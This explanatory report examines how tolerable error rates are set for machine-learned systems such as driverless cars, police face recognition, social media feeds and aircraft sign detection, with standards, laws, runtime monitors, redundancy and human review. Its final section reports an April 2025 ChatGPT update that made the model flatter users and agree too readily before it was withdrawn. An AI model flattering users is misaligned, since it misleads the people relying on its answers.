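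Someone who saw only the first row would expect the detector to find about two thirds of people, but it finds far fewer on foggy mornings. The estimate for fog is rough because it is based on only 22 people, and the true rate could be anywhere between about 10% and 44%. If several of them appeared in the same picture, the trials were not independent and the range is even wider. But even 44% is well below 65%, so the detector is probably worse in fog, and engineers know to collect more pictures on foggy mornings.

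The experiment used pictures that people had already labelled, so it tested how the method calculates failure rates but not silent running itself. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge several limits. The method assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation, counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one directly ahead, and never gives old evidence less weight. The number of situations also grows very quickly as conditions are added. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations, so the 24,650 people in this experiment would average 24 per situation, hardly more than there were in the fog. The estimate also leaves out any conditions that nobody thought to list.

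### Learning from a limited release

Kalra told Congress in 2017 that there was no proven, practical way to establish the safety of driverless cars before widespread use. She recommended starting with pilot projects in restricted places. At the time, American rules let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year under a safety exemption, and developers wanted as many as 100,000. Kalra suggested allowing a small number first and raising the limit once those vehicles had proved safe.

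The rule of three supports this approach, because it takes far fewer miles to rule out a very high death rate than to show a low one. A fleet with ten times the human death rate would kill someone every 9 million miles on average. Ruling out a rate that high takes 27.5 million miles without a death, which Waymo's cars now drive in about seven weeks. A company can then base each expansion on the miles its smaller fleet has already driven, provided the software and the roads have not changed too much in between.

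## What failure rate to require, and what the standards ask

Testing can show that a failure rate is below a certain figure, but somebody has to choose the figure. Safety engineers usually start from the amount of harm people will tolerate, convert it into a failure rate for the whole system, and divide that rate among the parts. A learned model's share is its error budget.

### From tolerable harm to an error budget

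In a hypothetical city, people will tolerate driverless cars striking two pedestrians per 100 million miles. The engineers allot half of that to wrong predictions, bad plans and faulty brakes, which leaves one per 100 million miles for missed detections.

Engineers measure a detector's errors per pedestrian, not per mile, so they also need to know how often cars encounter pedestrians. If cars have to slow down or steer for a pedestrian once every 10 miles, they have 10 million such encounters in 100 million miles. The system can therefore miss at most one pedestrian in 10 million.

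Suppose the engineers add a radar that brakes for any large object ahead, whatever the camera model detects. If the radar catches 99% of the pedestrians that the camera model misses, only one miss in 100 leads to a collision. The camera model can then miss one pedestrian in 100,000, 100 times as many as before, without causing more collisions.

With h for the tolerable collisions per mile, e for the encounters per mile and c for the share of misses that the second layer catches,

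largest tolerable miss rate = h / (e × (1 − c)).

The 99% is the weakest part of this calculation. It has to be the radar's success rate on the pedestrians the camera model misses, and those may be hard to detect by any means. A radar that finds 99% of all pedestrians might find only half of the ones the camera model misses. The camera model could then miss at most one pedestrian in 5 million, a limit 50 times as strict. The limit also depends on where the cars drive. In a district where they meet a pedestrian every 2 miles, it is five times as strict as in the original example.

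The same steps work for a police camera. Suppose a police force scans 6 million faces a year and will accept wrongly stopping 10 people. If its officers stopped six in ten of the people falsely flagged, as the Metropolitan Police did in the year to September 2025, the force could accept about 17 false alerts, or one in 360,000 faces. The Metropolitan Police's actual rate that year was one in 310,000, slightly above this hypothetical limit.

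Engineers can't convert a tolerable amount of harm from a social media feed into an error rate for its ranking model, because nobody knows how many videos about self-harm, shown to whom and how quickly, lead to one case of serious harm.

### An error budget for an aircraft warning system

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers an aircraft emergency braking system that uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs during taxiing. When the system detects a sign, it can warn the pilots or brake by itself. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, derives an allowable failure rate for the warning only.

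The pilots look out for signs themselves, so engineers class a missing or false warning as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts using a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole. After they adjust for the length of a flight and the number of signs an aircraft meets, the network and its supporting software may fail to report a sign in at most one taxi run in 5,000.

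The system takes 12 pictures before it is too late to stop, and it confirms a sign if the network finds one in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more pictures. If m is the chance of failing on one picture, and the pictures are independent, then

chance of missing the sign = the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 12. The result reaches the limit of one in 5,000 when m is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, at which the system would miss about one sign in 20,000.

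A network that overlooks a sign in one picture out of ten would be good enough for this job. That is far more lenient than the one-in-a-billion rates usual in aviation, because the pilots are the main safeguard and the network gets 12 chances. The acceptable failure rate also depends on how many sightings the system needs for confirmation. By the same formula, the network could fail on about 17% of pictures if the system needed five sightings, but only about 8% if it needed seven. Needing fewer sightings would make false warnings more likely. Pai leaves false warnings for later work and acknowledges that ignoring them makes his requirements too optimistic.

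This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, but successive pictures of one sign look much alike. In the extreme case, the network would find the sign in all 12 pictures or in none. It could then meet the 10% requirement and still miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai accepts that the pictures are not independent. He argues that engineers may assume independence to set a requirement but not to check that the network meets it, so they have to test the network on real sequences of pictures. That is a fair defence, but it means a score of 90% on single pictures can't show that the network is good enough. To protect the aircraft, the network can miss a sign at most once in 5,000 taxi runs. Showing that takes 15,000 runs past a sign without a miss, by the rule of three.

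### Which comparison to use

The limit in the pedestrian example was arbitrary, but a real limit needs a justification. The easiest comparison is with the average human driver, whose crash rate can be found in ordinary crash statistics. If driverless cars are safer than the average driver and replace average drivers, fewer people get hurt.

But bad drivers raise the average. If people who crash six times as often as everyone else drive a tenth of all miles, the average crash rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 times that of the other drivers. A fleet that crashes 20% less often than average would still crash 1.2 times as often as those other drivers, so any of them who switched to it would become 20% more likely to be in a crash.

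Regulators have tended to choose a stricter comparison. The UN's draft rules require a system to "perform at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Nobody keeps crash statistics for such drivers alone, so a regulator has to define a model driver. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for cars that keep their lane automatically, describes one who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising that another vehicle is cutting in. The automated car should avoid every collision that this driver would avoid.

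Unlike a crash rate, a comparison with a careful driver applies to single events, such as the collision in Santa Monica or a car illegally passing a school bus. But people may disagree about what a careful driver would have done.

Others would compare a driverless car with the best available alternative, perhaps a sober driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking, or a bus. This standard prevents a company from taking credit for being safer than old cars and drunk drivers, and it gets stricter as the alternatives improve. But if applied rigidly, it could ban a fleet that is safer than nearly every car on the road.

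An absolute limit stays the same however dangerous the alternatives are. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as the most that an industry may impose on members of the public, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, someone who travels 10,000 miles a year has a risk of roughly one in 9,000, just over the upper limit. To bring that risk down to one in a million, a driverless fleet would need to be about 100 times as safe as human drivers.

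Absolute limits make more sense where no human does the same job. No officer can compare every passer-by with 17,000 photographs, so there is hardly any human benchmark for live face recognition. For feeds, the obvious alternative is a chronological list, which has its own drawbacks.

A law can also combine comparisons. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall.

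### Releasing a system that is merely better

Releasing a fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers would save lives compared with waiting for a better one. If driverless cars took over a tenth of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would save about 700 lives a year. Releasing it three years before a much safer fleet was ready would save about 2,100 lives.

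*The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report by Kalra and Groves (2017), compares releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, partly because cars on the road encounter the rare events that engineers need to know about.

The first objection is that nobody can drive enough miles before release to confirm a 20% reduction in deaths. Comparing injury rates takes far less driving, but a fleet with fewer injuries doesn't necessarily have fewer deaths.

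Crashes by the early fleet could also delay the better cars. In the example above, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths would save about 2,800 lives a year. If a few terrible crashes led to a ban that delayed the better fleet by nine months, the delay would lose as many lives as the early release had saved. Nobody can say how likely such a ban is, though California's freeway ban shows that regulators can also impose narrower restrictions.

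Total deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose that of every 100 people killed in crashes with human drivers, 80 are in vehicles and 20 are on foot. If a driverless fleet killed 40 of each over the same distance, total deaths would fall by 20%, but deaths would double among pedestrians, who never chose to use the fleet. A limit on total deaths alone would allow this, so a regulator might also require that no group's risk rise.

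These objections are weak against a fleet that is much safer than human drivers and that its owner can quickly take off certain roads. According to Waymo's injury figures, its city service is such a fleet. If a fleet is barely safer than human drivers, the expected benefit is small and very uncertain, so a limited release is much easier to defend than a general one.

### What the technical standards ask

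Engineers in many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that keep people safe. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates. The middle column applies to systems that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the right column applies to systems that work continuously or more often.

| Level | Dangerous failures each time the system has to act | Dangerous failures per hour |
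|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A failure limit needs a unit. Rabanser and colleagues give a single limit of one in 100,000 for level 4 without a unit, but that figure is the strict end of the level 4 range for systems that rarely act.

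These rates are of limited use for a learned model, because engineers calculate them only for random hardware failures. For software flaws, the standard prescribes methods of specification, review and testing, which become more demanding at each level. Those methods assume that somebody wrote the software to a specification and that a reviewer can read it and see what it does.

ISO 26262, the version for cars, has the same division. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and by how easily the driver could control it. The ratings determine a level from A to D. At level D, dangerous failures caused by random hardware faults must occur less than once in 100 million hours. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for software.

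*Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions* (Si, Krini and colleagues) explains why ISO 26262 fits neural networks badly. Under the standard, developers divide a function into smaller ones, write a specification for each, and test each part against it. A neural network that turns a picture into a list of pedestrians has no parts whose meaning a person could specify.

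ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault in the car, such as low sun blinding its camera. Si and colleagues object that the 2019 version dealt mainly with driver assistance, where a human can take over. The 2022 edition extended the standard to cars that drive themselves. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and to set their own criteria for the remaining risk.

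Si and colleagues would like future standards to include minimum scores for functions such as pedestrian detection, but they don't propose what those scores should be. They suggest testing detectors on people 10 to 20 and 30 to 50 metres away, and giving most weight to recall, the share of pedestrians that the detector finds. Precision, the share of its detections that are right, would count for less, because false detections mostly cause unnecessary braking. They also calculate that a detector with a score of 90.2% would reach 97.3% if the car accepted a pedestrian found in at least two out of three pictures. This calculation assumes that the pictures are independent, as in Pai's example.

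Two newer documents deal with learned models more directly, though neither sets a maximum error rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles, including how developers choose training and test data and monitor a model after release. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. It also lists topics the argument must cover, so that developers don't overlook a hazard.

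The best-known required failure rate comes from aviation. Rabanser and colleagues give the American target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. European guidance on large aircraft explains how regulators reached the same figure. Historically, there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, so system failures may cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that about 100 different failures could destroy an aircraft and divided this error budget equally among them, which allows each one per billion flight hours. They acknowledged that the 100 was arbitrary.

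Even this number doesn't apply to ordinary aircraft software. Pai explains that engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware but control software flaws through a rigorous development process. He expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components as well, and some European guidance already proposes them.

| Standard | Failure rate | Process for software or AI |
|---|---|---|
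| IEC 61508 | Yes, for random hardware failures | Methods that depend on the integrity level |
| ISO 26262 | Yes, for random hardware failures | Specification and testing of each part |
| ISO 21448 | No; developers set their own criteria | Search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Requirements for data, testing and monitoring |
| UL 4600 | No | A safety case |
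| Guidance for large aircraft | Yes, one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure | Development rigour that depends on severity |

A developer who follows all of these standards still has to work out how often a particular model may be wrong.

### European law on faces and feeds

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lives, but it sets no number for "appropriate". Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. They must also manage risks until those that remain are acceptable. Developers are the first to judge both what is appropriate and what is acceptable.

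These duties were to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The European standards that would give developers more detail were late, and the EU postponed the dates. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety laws.

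Only some face recognition counts as high-risk. The list includes systems that identify people from a distance by searching a database, sort people by sensitive traits such as race, or infer emotions. It leaves out software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

Someone has to check a high-risk biometric system before it goes on sale. Developers may do this themselves if they have fully applied the official standards. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor. Once the system is in use, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities from the two-person rule, which weakens it where a false match may do the most harm.

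The postponement doesn't affect the Act's ban on live face recognition by police in public places, which has applied since February 2025. The ban has exceptions, such as searching for a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or finding a suspect in a serious crime. It applies however accurate the system is. The Act doesn't cover London's cameras, because they are outside the EU.

Social media feeds are not on the high-risk list, but the Digital Services Act covers those on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, such a platform must assess the "systemic" risks of its service at least once a year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They include illegal content, harm to minors and serious harm to physical or mental wellbeing, and the assessment must consider how the recommender system contributes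 to them.

Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as changing the recommender system. The Act also requires a yearly independent audit and at least one feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. But it sets no limit on prevalence or on how many sad videos a teenager may see. The European Commission therefore has to argue that a platform's assessment or measures were inadequate, as it has against TikTok and Meta, and can't point to a number that the platform has exceeded.

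### UN and British rules for automated vehicles

The AI Act largely leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle laws. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global regulations for self-driving cars. UN News (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must have audited procedures for managing safety, monitor their cars after release, and equip them to record safety data.

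Manufacturers have to test a system in simulation, on a track and on the road, and present a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulations don't set a single number for performance (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor therefore has to judge whether a manufacturer's argument is convincing, and two assessors might disagree.

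The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. An official of the working party that prepared the rules expected them to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead reported that they would take effect in about one month. The dates may differ because the two agreements have different procedures.

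Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a human watching the road. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and official inspectors can investigate incidents. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### American rules for automated vehicles

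American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the federal regulator, can order a recall if a vehicle turns out to be unsafe. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the federal standards are written mainly for vehicles with a human driver. They don't cover how well software drives.

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars without manual controls. The car would still have to stop within the same distance, but testers would measure it from the moment the software sends the braking command, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car could therefore pass the test even if its software never braked for pedestrians. On the same day, NHTSA withdrew its plan for a voluntary programme to evaluate and oversee automated vehicles.

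A company whose car doesn't meet the existing standards can apply for an exemption. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox, which makes robotaxis without the usual driver's controls, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), NHTSA can authorise Zoox's operations step by step as the technology matures, but Zoox also needs permission from the states. This arrangement is close to the limited release that Kalra recommended in 2017.

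The same day, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first national performance standards for automated vehicles. A consortium run with an affiliate of the engineering society SAE will gather data for the standards. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. In Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, says he wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes.

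American law requires vehicle standards to be objective, which makes it hard to rely on an assessor's opinion of a safety case. NHTSA (2026) asked the public how the UN's draft rules might relate to any American ones, and the answer depends largely on this requirement. Clear tests are easier to enforce, but a company can train its software for tests it knows in advance. A car that passes may still fail when traffic cones are laid out slightly differently than in the test.

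The timetable is also tight. Morrison aims to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but the three-year research project would run until July 2029 if counted from its announcement. In mid-November 2026, Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reported a proposal on vehicle lights and a workshop planned for December, but no proposed performance standard.

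In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to make safety management systems mandatory, lift the caps on deployment, and set up a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Requiring safety management systems would bring American rules closer to the UN's. Overriding state laws could remove a check, depending on how Congress wrote the law, because a state agency, California's motor vehicle department, barred Waymo from freeways.

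### Limits in the three deployments

| Deployment | Unit of failure | Numerical limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds | Views of prohibited content, as a share of all views; no agreed unit for harm that builds up over time | None | Independent auditors and the European Commission |
| Face recognition on phones | A stranger unlocking the phone, per person who tries | None in the AI Act; Apple promises less than one in a million | Mostly the manufacturer |
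| Face recognition by police | False alerts per face scanned, and listed people missed | None in the AI Act; developers must declare accuracy from December 2027 | In the EU, the developer or an outside assessor, then national authorities; in London, the force itself and the courts |
| Self-driving cars | Crashes per mile, and violations per situation, such as school buses passed illegally per bus met | None for driving; braking distance only | Under the 1958 UN agreement, an approval authority; in the US, the manufacturer before sale, then NHTSA and the states |

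## Designing systems that tolerate a model's errors

Developers who can't make a model accurate enough can build safeguards around it. Some of these safeguards check the input before the model runs, some check the answer before anything acts on it, and others limit the damage when an error gets through. Any safeguard can fail, and several can fail together.

### Checking the input

A monitor is a separate program that watches a model in use. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built several monitors for a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

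One monitor takes the aircraft's position and angle from other instruments and compares them with fixed limits, without analyzing the picture itself. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees. If any value is outside its limits, the monitor rejects the picture. Engineers can verify such explicit rules, but the rules can't detect a problem that leaves the instrument readings unchanged, such as the fog, blur or noise that the researchers added to the test pictures.

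Another monitor checks for unfamiliar pictures. It measures four properties, such as brightness and colour saturation, and rejects a picture if any of them is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures. If each measurement wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures, independently of the others, the monitor rejects 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of them. At ten pictures a second, that is a false alarm every two or three seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of these but delay the response to a real problem. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns or train operators to ignore alerts.

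Models handle some unfamiliar pictures correctly and fail on some ordinary ones, perhaps because a pedestrian is half hidden behind a van. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor to predict a person detector's errors directly, using pictures labelled by whether the detector had missed anybody. The monitor compares the detector's internal calculations with a general-purpose image model's description of the same picture, and rejects the picture if the two don't match.

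The researchers set the monitor's threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of the pictures in which the detector had missed nobody. In a test on ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people across all pictures and 84.5% of those in pictures the monitor accepted. With three methods that look for unfamiliar inputs, the second figure was only 65.1% to 65.5%, hardly better than with no monitor. The comparison favours the new monitor because, unlike them, it learned from examples of missed people. But a simpler monitor trained with the same labels reached only 69.1%.

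Even in the pictures the monitor accepted, the detector missed about one person in six. The gain was also smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many pictures the monitor rejected, which matters because a car that had to slow down for half of all pictures would be of little use, even if the detector did well on the rest.

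### Declining to answer

A model can also pass on every case in which its confidence is below a threshold, either to another model or to a person. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) gives the usual two measures of such a system:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered.

Suppose a model gets a million cases a day, answers 90% of them, and is wrong in 0.1% of its answers. It makes 900 errors a day and leaves 100,000 cases for people to decide. If it had answered those cases too and got 5% of them wrong, it would have made 5,900 errors in total.

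But the cases that a model declines may be hard for people too. If people get 1% of them wrong, they add 1,000 errors, more than the model makes on the cases it handles itself, even though it handles nine times as many. At a minute per case, the reviews would also require about 200 people working eight hours a day.

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues measured how well several methods choose which cases to decline. The models in the table classified records of computer networks or a control system as normal or abnormal. The test data included kinds of attack and fault absent from the training data. All figures except those in the last column are shares of all cases.

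| Task and model | When the model declines | Errors if it answers everything | Errors left | Cases declined | Declined cases it would have got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, random forest | Confidence below 80% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0.1% | 24% |
| Network attacks, logistic regression | Confidence below 80% | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62% | 37% |
| Network attacks, random forest | Unfamiliar input, or confidence in roughly the lowest 15% | 12.3% | 2.3% | 24% | 41% |
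| Control system leaks, XGBoost | Unfamiliar input | 12.6% | 0.1% | 12.5% | 99% |

The same 80% threshold had almost no effect on the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, but made the simpler logistic regression decline most of its cases. The random forest assigned high confidence to nearly all its answers, including the wrong ones. A developer therefore has to use test results to choose the threshold for each model.

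The last row is close to ideal because almost every declined case would have been an error. About 12% of the cases in that test were unfamiliar, so most of the errors probably came from a kind of leak the model had never seen, which was easy to recognise as new.

Results on pictures were worse. On one set of photographs, a model that got 40.8% of all cases wrong could reduce this to 13.9% by declining to answer some of them. But its correct answers also fell, from 59.2% to 33.7% of all cases, so 29% of the answers it still gave were wrong.

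Letting a model decline to answer works least well when conditions change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested models under increasing distribution shift, including a cancer detector on images from a different hospital. As the shift grew, the models became worse at picking out the cases they could answer correctly. A common correction that improves calibration didn't help, because it changes the confidence scores without ranking the cases better. A hospital that buys such a model would have to use data from its own patients to check the model's error rate on the cases it answers.

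A system can also check a model's answer by rerunning the model on slightly altered copies of the input, and withhold the answer if the results differ. *Safety* notes that rigorous versions of this check can take several thousand times as much computing as an ordinary answer, which is usually too slow for a car.

### Redundancy

A system with two channels gets two answers to the same question, perhaps from a camera model and a radar. As with the two checkers described earlier, independent miss rates of one in 1,000 combine to one in a million. But suppose 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. With p for the miss rate of each channel and β for the share of misses with a common cause,

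chance that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If two channels each miss with probability 0.001 and 5% of those misses are common to both, the probability that both miss is 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.00095², or about one in 20,000. That is 50 times as often as if all their misses were independent. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, since it would remove only the independent misses. To reach one in 500,000 with two channels, engineers would have to reduce the common share from 5% to 0.1%.

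Models trained on similar data share many causes of error. If neither training set contains a horse on a slip road, both models may misjudge one. They may rely on the same shortcut, or repeat the mistakes of the people who labelled the pictures. Developers also often adapt the same general model, so both versions inherit its flaws.

Two models can fail on the same input without sharing a flaw, because some inputs are hard for any model. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to see, each model independently misses 10% of those, and neither misses anyone else. Each model then misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and both miss the same pedestrian in one case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1).

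In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson found the same problem in ordinary software. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program independently, then ran every version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

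Sensors that measure different things have fewer causes of error in common. A camera can't see in the dark, but a lidar can because it supplies its own light. Heavy fog can affect both, though, and neither can detect a child hidden behind a parked van.

Engineers must also decide what the car does when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel detects a pedestrian, it misses fewer pedestrians than if it brakes only when both do, but it makes more false stops because it responds to the false detections of both channels. Zoppi and colleagues describe running a backup model only when the main one gives no answer. This saves computing and leaves fewer cases undecided, but the backup can't correct errors the main model makes confidently, because it doesn't run in those cases.

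### Simple checks and safe states

A rule-based monitor can stop a dangerous action without understanding the scene. In a car, it might take the speed and the distance to the nearest solid object, and brake if the distance is less than

v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes engage and a the braking deceleration. At 30 mph, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 18 metres. The monitor doesn't need to know whether the object is a woman with a bicycle or a fallen tree, so it would work even if a model kept changing its label for her.

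The rule can still fail if one of its assumptions is wrong. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the car needs about 33 metres to stop, and a monitor that allows only 18 metres will brake too late. The monitor also can't react to something the sensors miss, or to a child still behind a parked car. A more cautious rule would stop the car for harmless objects, and sudden stops can cause rear-end crashes.

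Checking a model's output is useful only if the system has something safe to do when the check rejects that output. Engineers call this a safe state. A phone that rejects its owner's face asks for the passcode. A car can slow down and stop, though stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous, and a fleet that stops all at once can block traffic across a city. A train can stop more safely because signals keep other trains away. Zoppi and colleagues point out that an aircraft in flight can't stop, so its systems have to keep working without the rejected output.

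A feed's safe state has to be a plainer feed, because showing nothing would be safe but useless. If the software can't confirm that a video has passed its content checks, it can leave it out and show posts from accounts the user follows instead. The fallback must not depend on the part that failed, and Instagram's strictest setting may have done so in the Reels error. A fallback also won't start unless something detects a problem, and a feed that slowly fills with sad videos may never trigger an alarm.

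In a police face search, the safe state is to return no name and leave the investigation where it was. The software could refuse a blurred picture, or return an empty list when every score is low instead of the 20 most similar faces. Some offenders would go unidentified, but detectives can look for other evidence after an empty result, whereas nobody can give an innocent person back six months spent in jail. *Safety* recommends making automated actions possible to undo and giving people a way to appeal. An arrest can't be fully undone, so police need to check a match before they arrest anyone.

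### Human review

Many designs send the remaining doubtful cases to a person. The reviewer sees the input and usually the model's suggestion, which they approve or reject. The protection this gives depends on how often the reviewer rejects wrong suggestions.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans and showed them a suggestion for each that supposedly came from an AI system. For 12 scans, the suggestion was deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

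A related problem is that people supervising a system that usually works can miss its failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well in both conditions, so the other duties were an important part of the problem. Modern driving systems fail much less often than the automation in this experiment, which might make a robotaxi supervisor's task even harder.

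People are more likely to miss rare errors than common ones, even when no machine has suggested an answer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many such misses were hasty responses, which people could correct if allowed to change their last answer. A reviewer's screen should therefore make it easy to go back and change an answer.

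Reviewing face searches is also hard, because the software selects people who look alike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates from a passport database, and they made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Daily practice alone evidently doesn't teach people to do this well, perhaps because they rarely find out when they were wrong.

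These studies suggest having the reviewer decide before seeing the model's suggestion, and having a second reviewer decide without seeing the first one's answer. Managers can also mix in test cases with known answers, as airports do with images of fake weapons. Reviewers then see errors more often, and managers can measure how many they catch. These steps take time, and a company that relies on people to check 100,000 cases a day may be reluctant to slow them down.

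### After release

Some errors get past all of these safeguards, so the last protection is to find a fault before it does much harm. In a staged rollout, a company releases a new version to a small share of users or vehicles and expands the release only if the results are good.

Releasing a new version in small stages exposes common faults quickly but often leaves rare ones undetected. If a fleet gives 51,000 rides a day, about as many as Waymo's in California, and 1% of its cars get the new version, those cars give 510 rides a day. A fault that occurs once in 100 rides would appear about five times on the first day. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 rides has only a 30% chance of appearing in a week, yet it would occur about five times a day after a full release. The company therefore still has to watch for problems once every car has the new version.

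Monitoring also has to measure the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and withdrew it a few days later. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and users' approval could not reveal the problem because people often like flattery. A social platform that judges a new ranking model by viewing time could make the same mistake.

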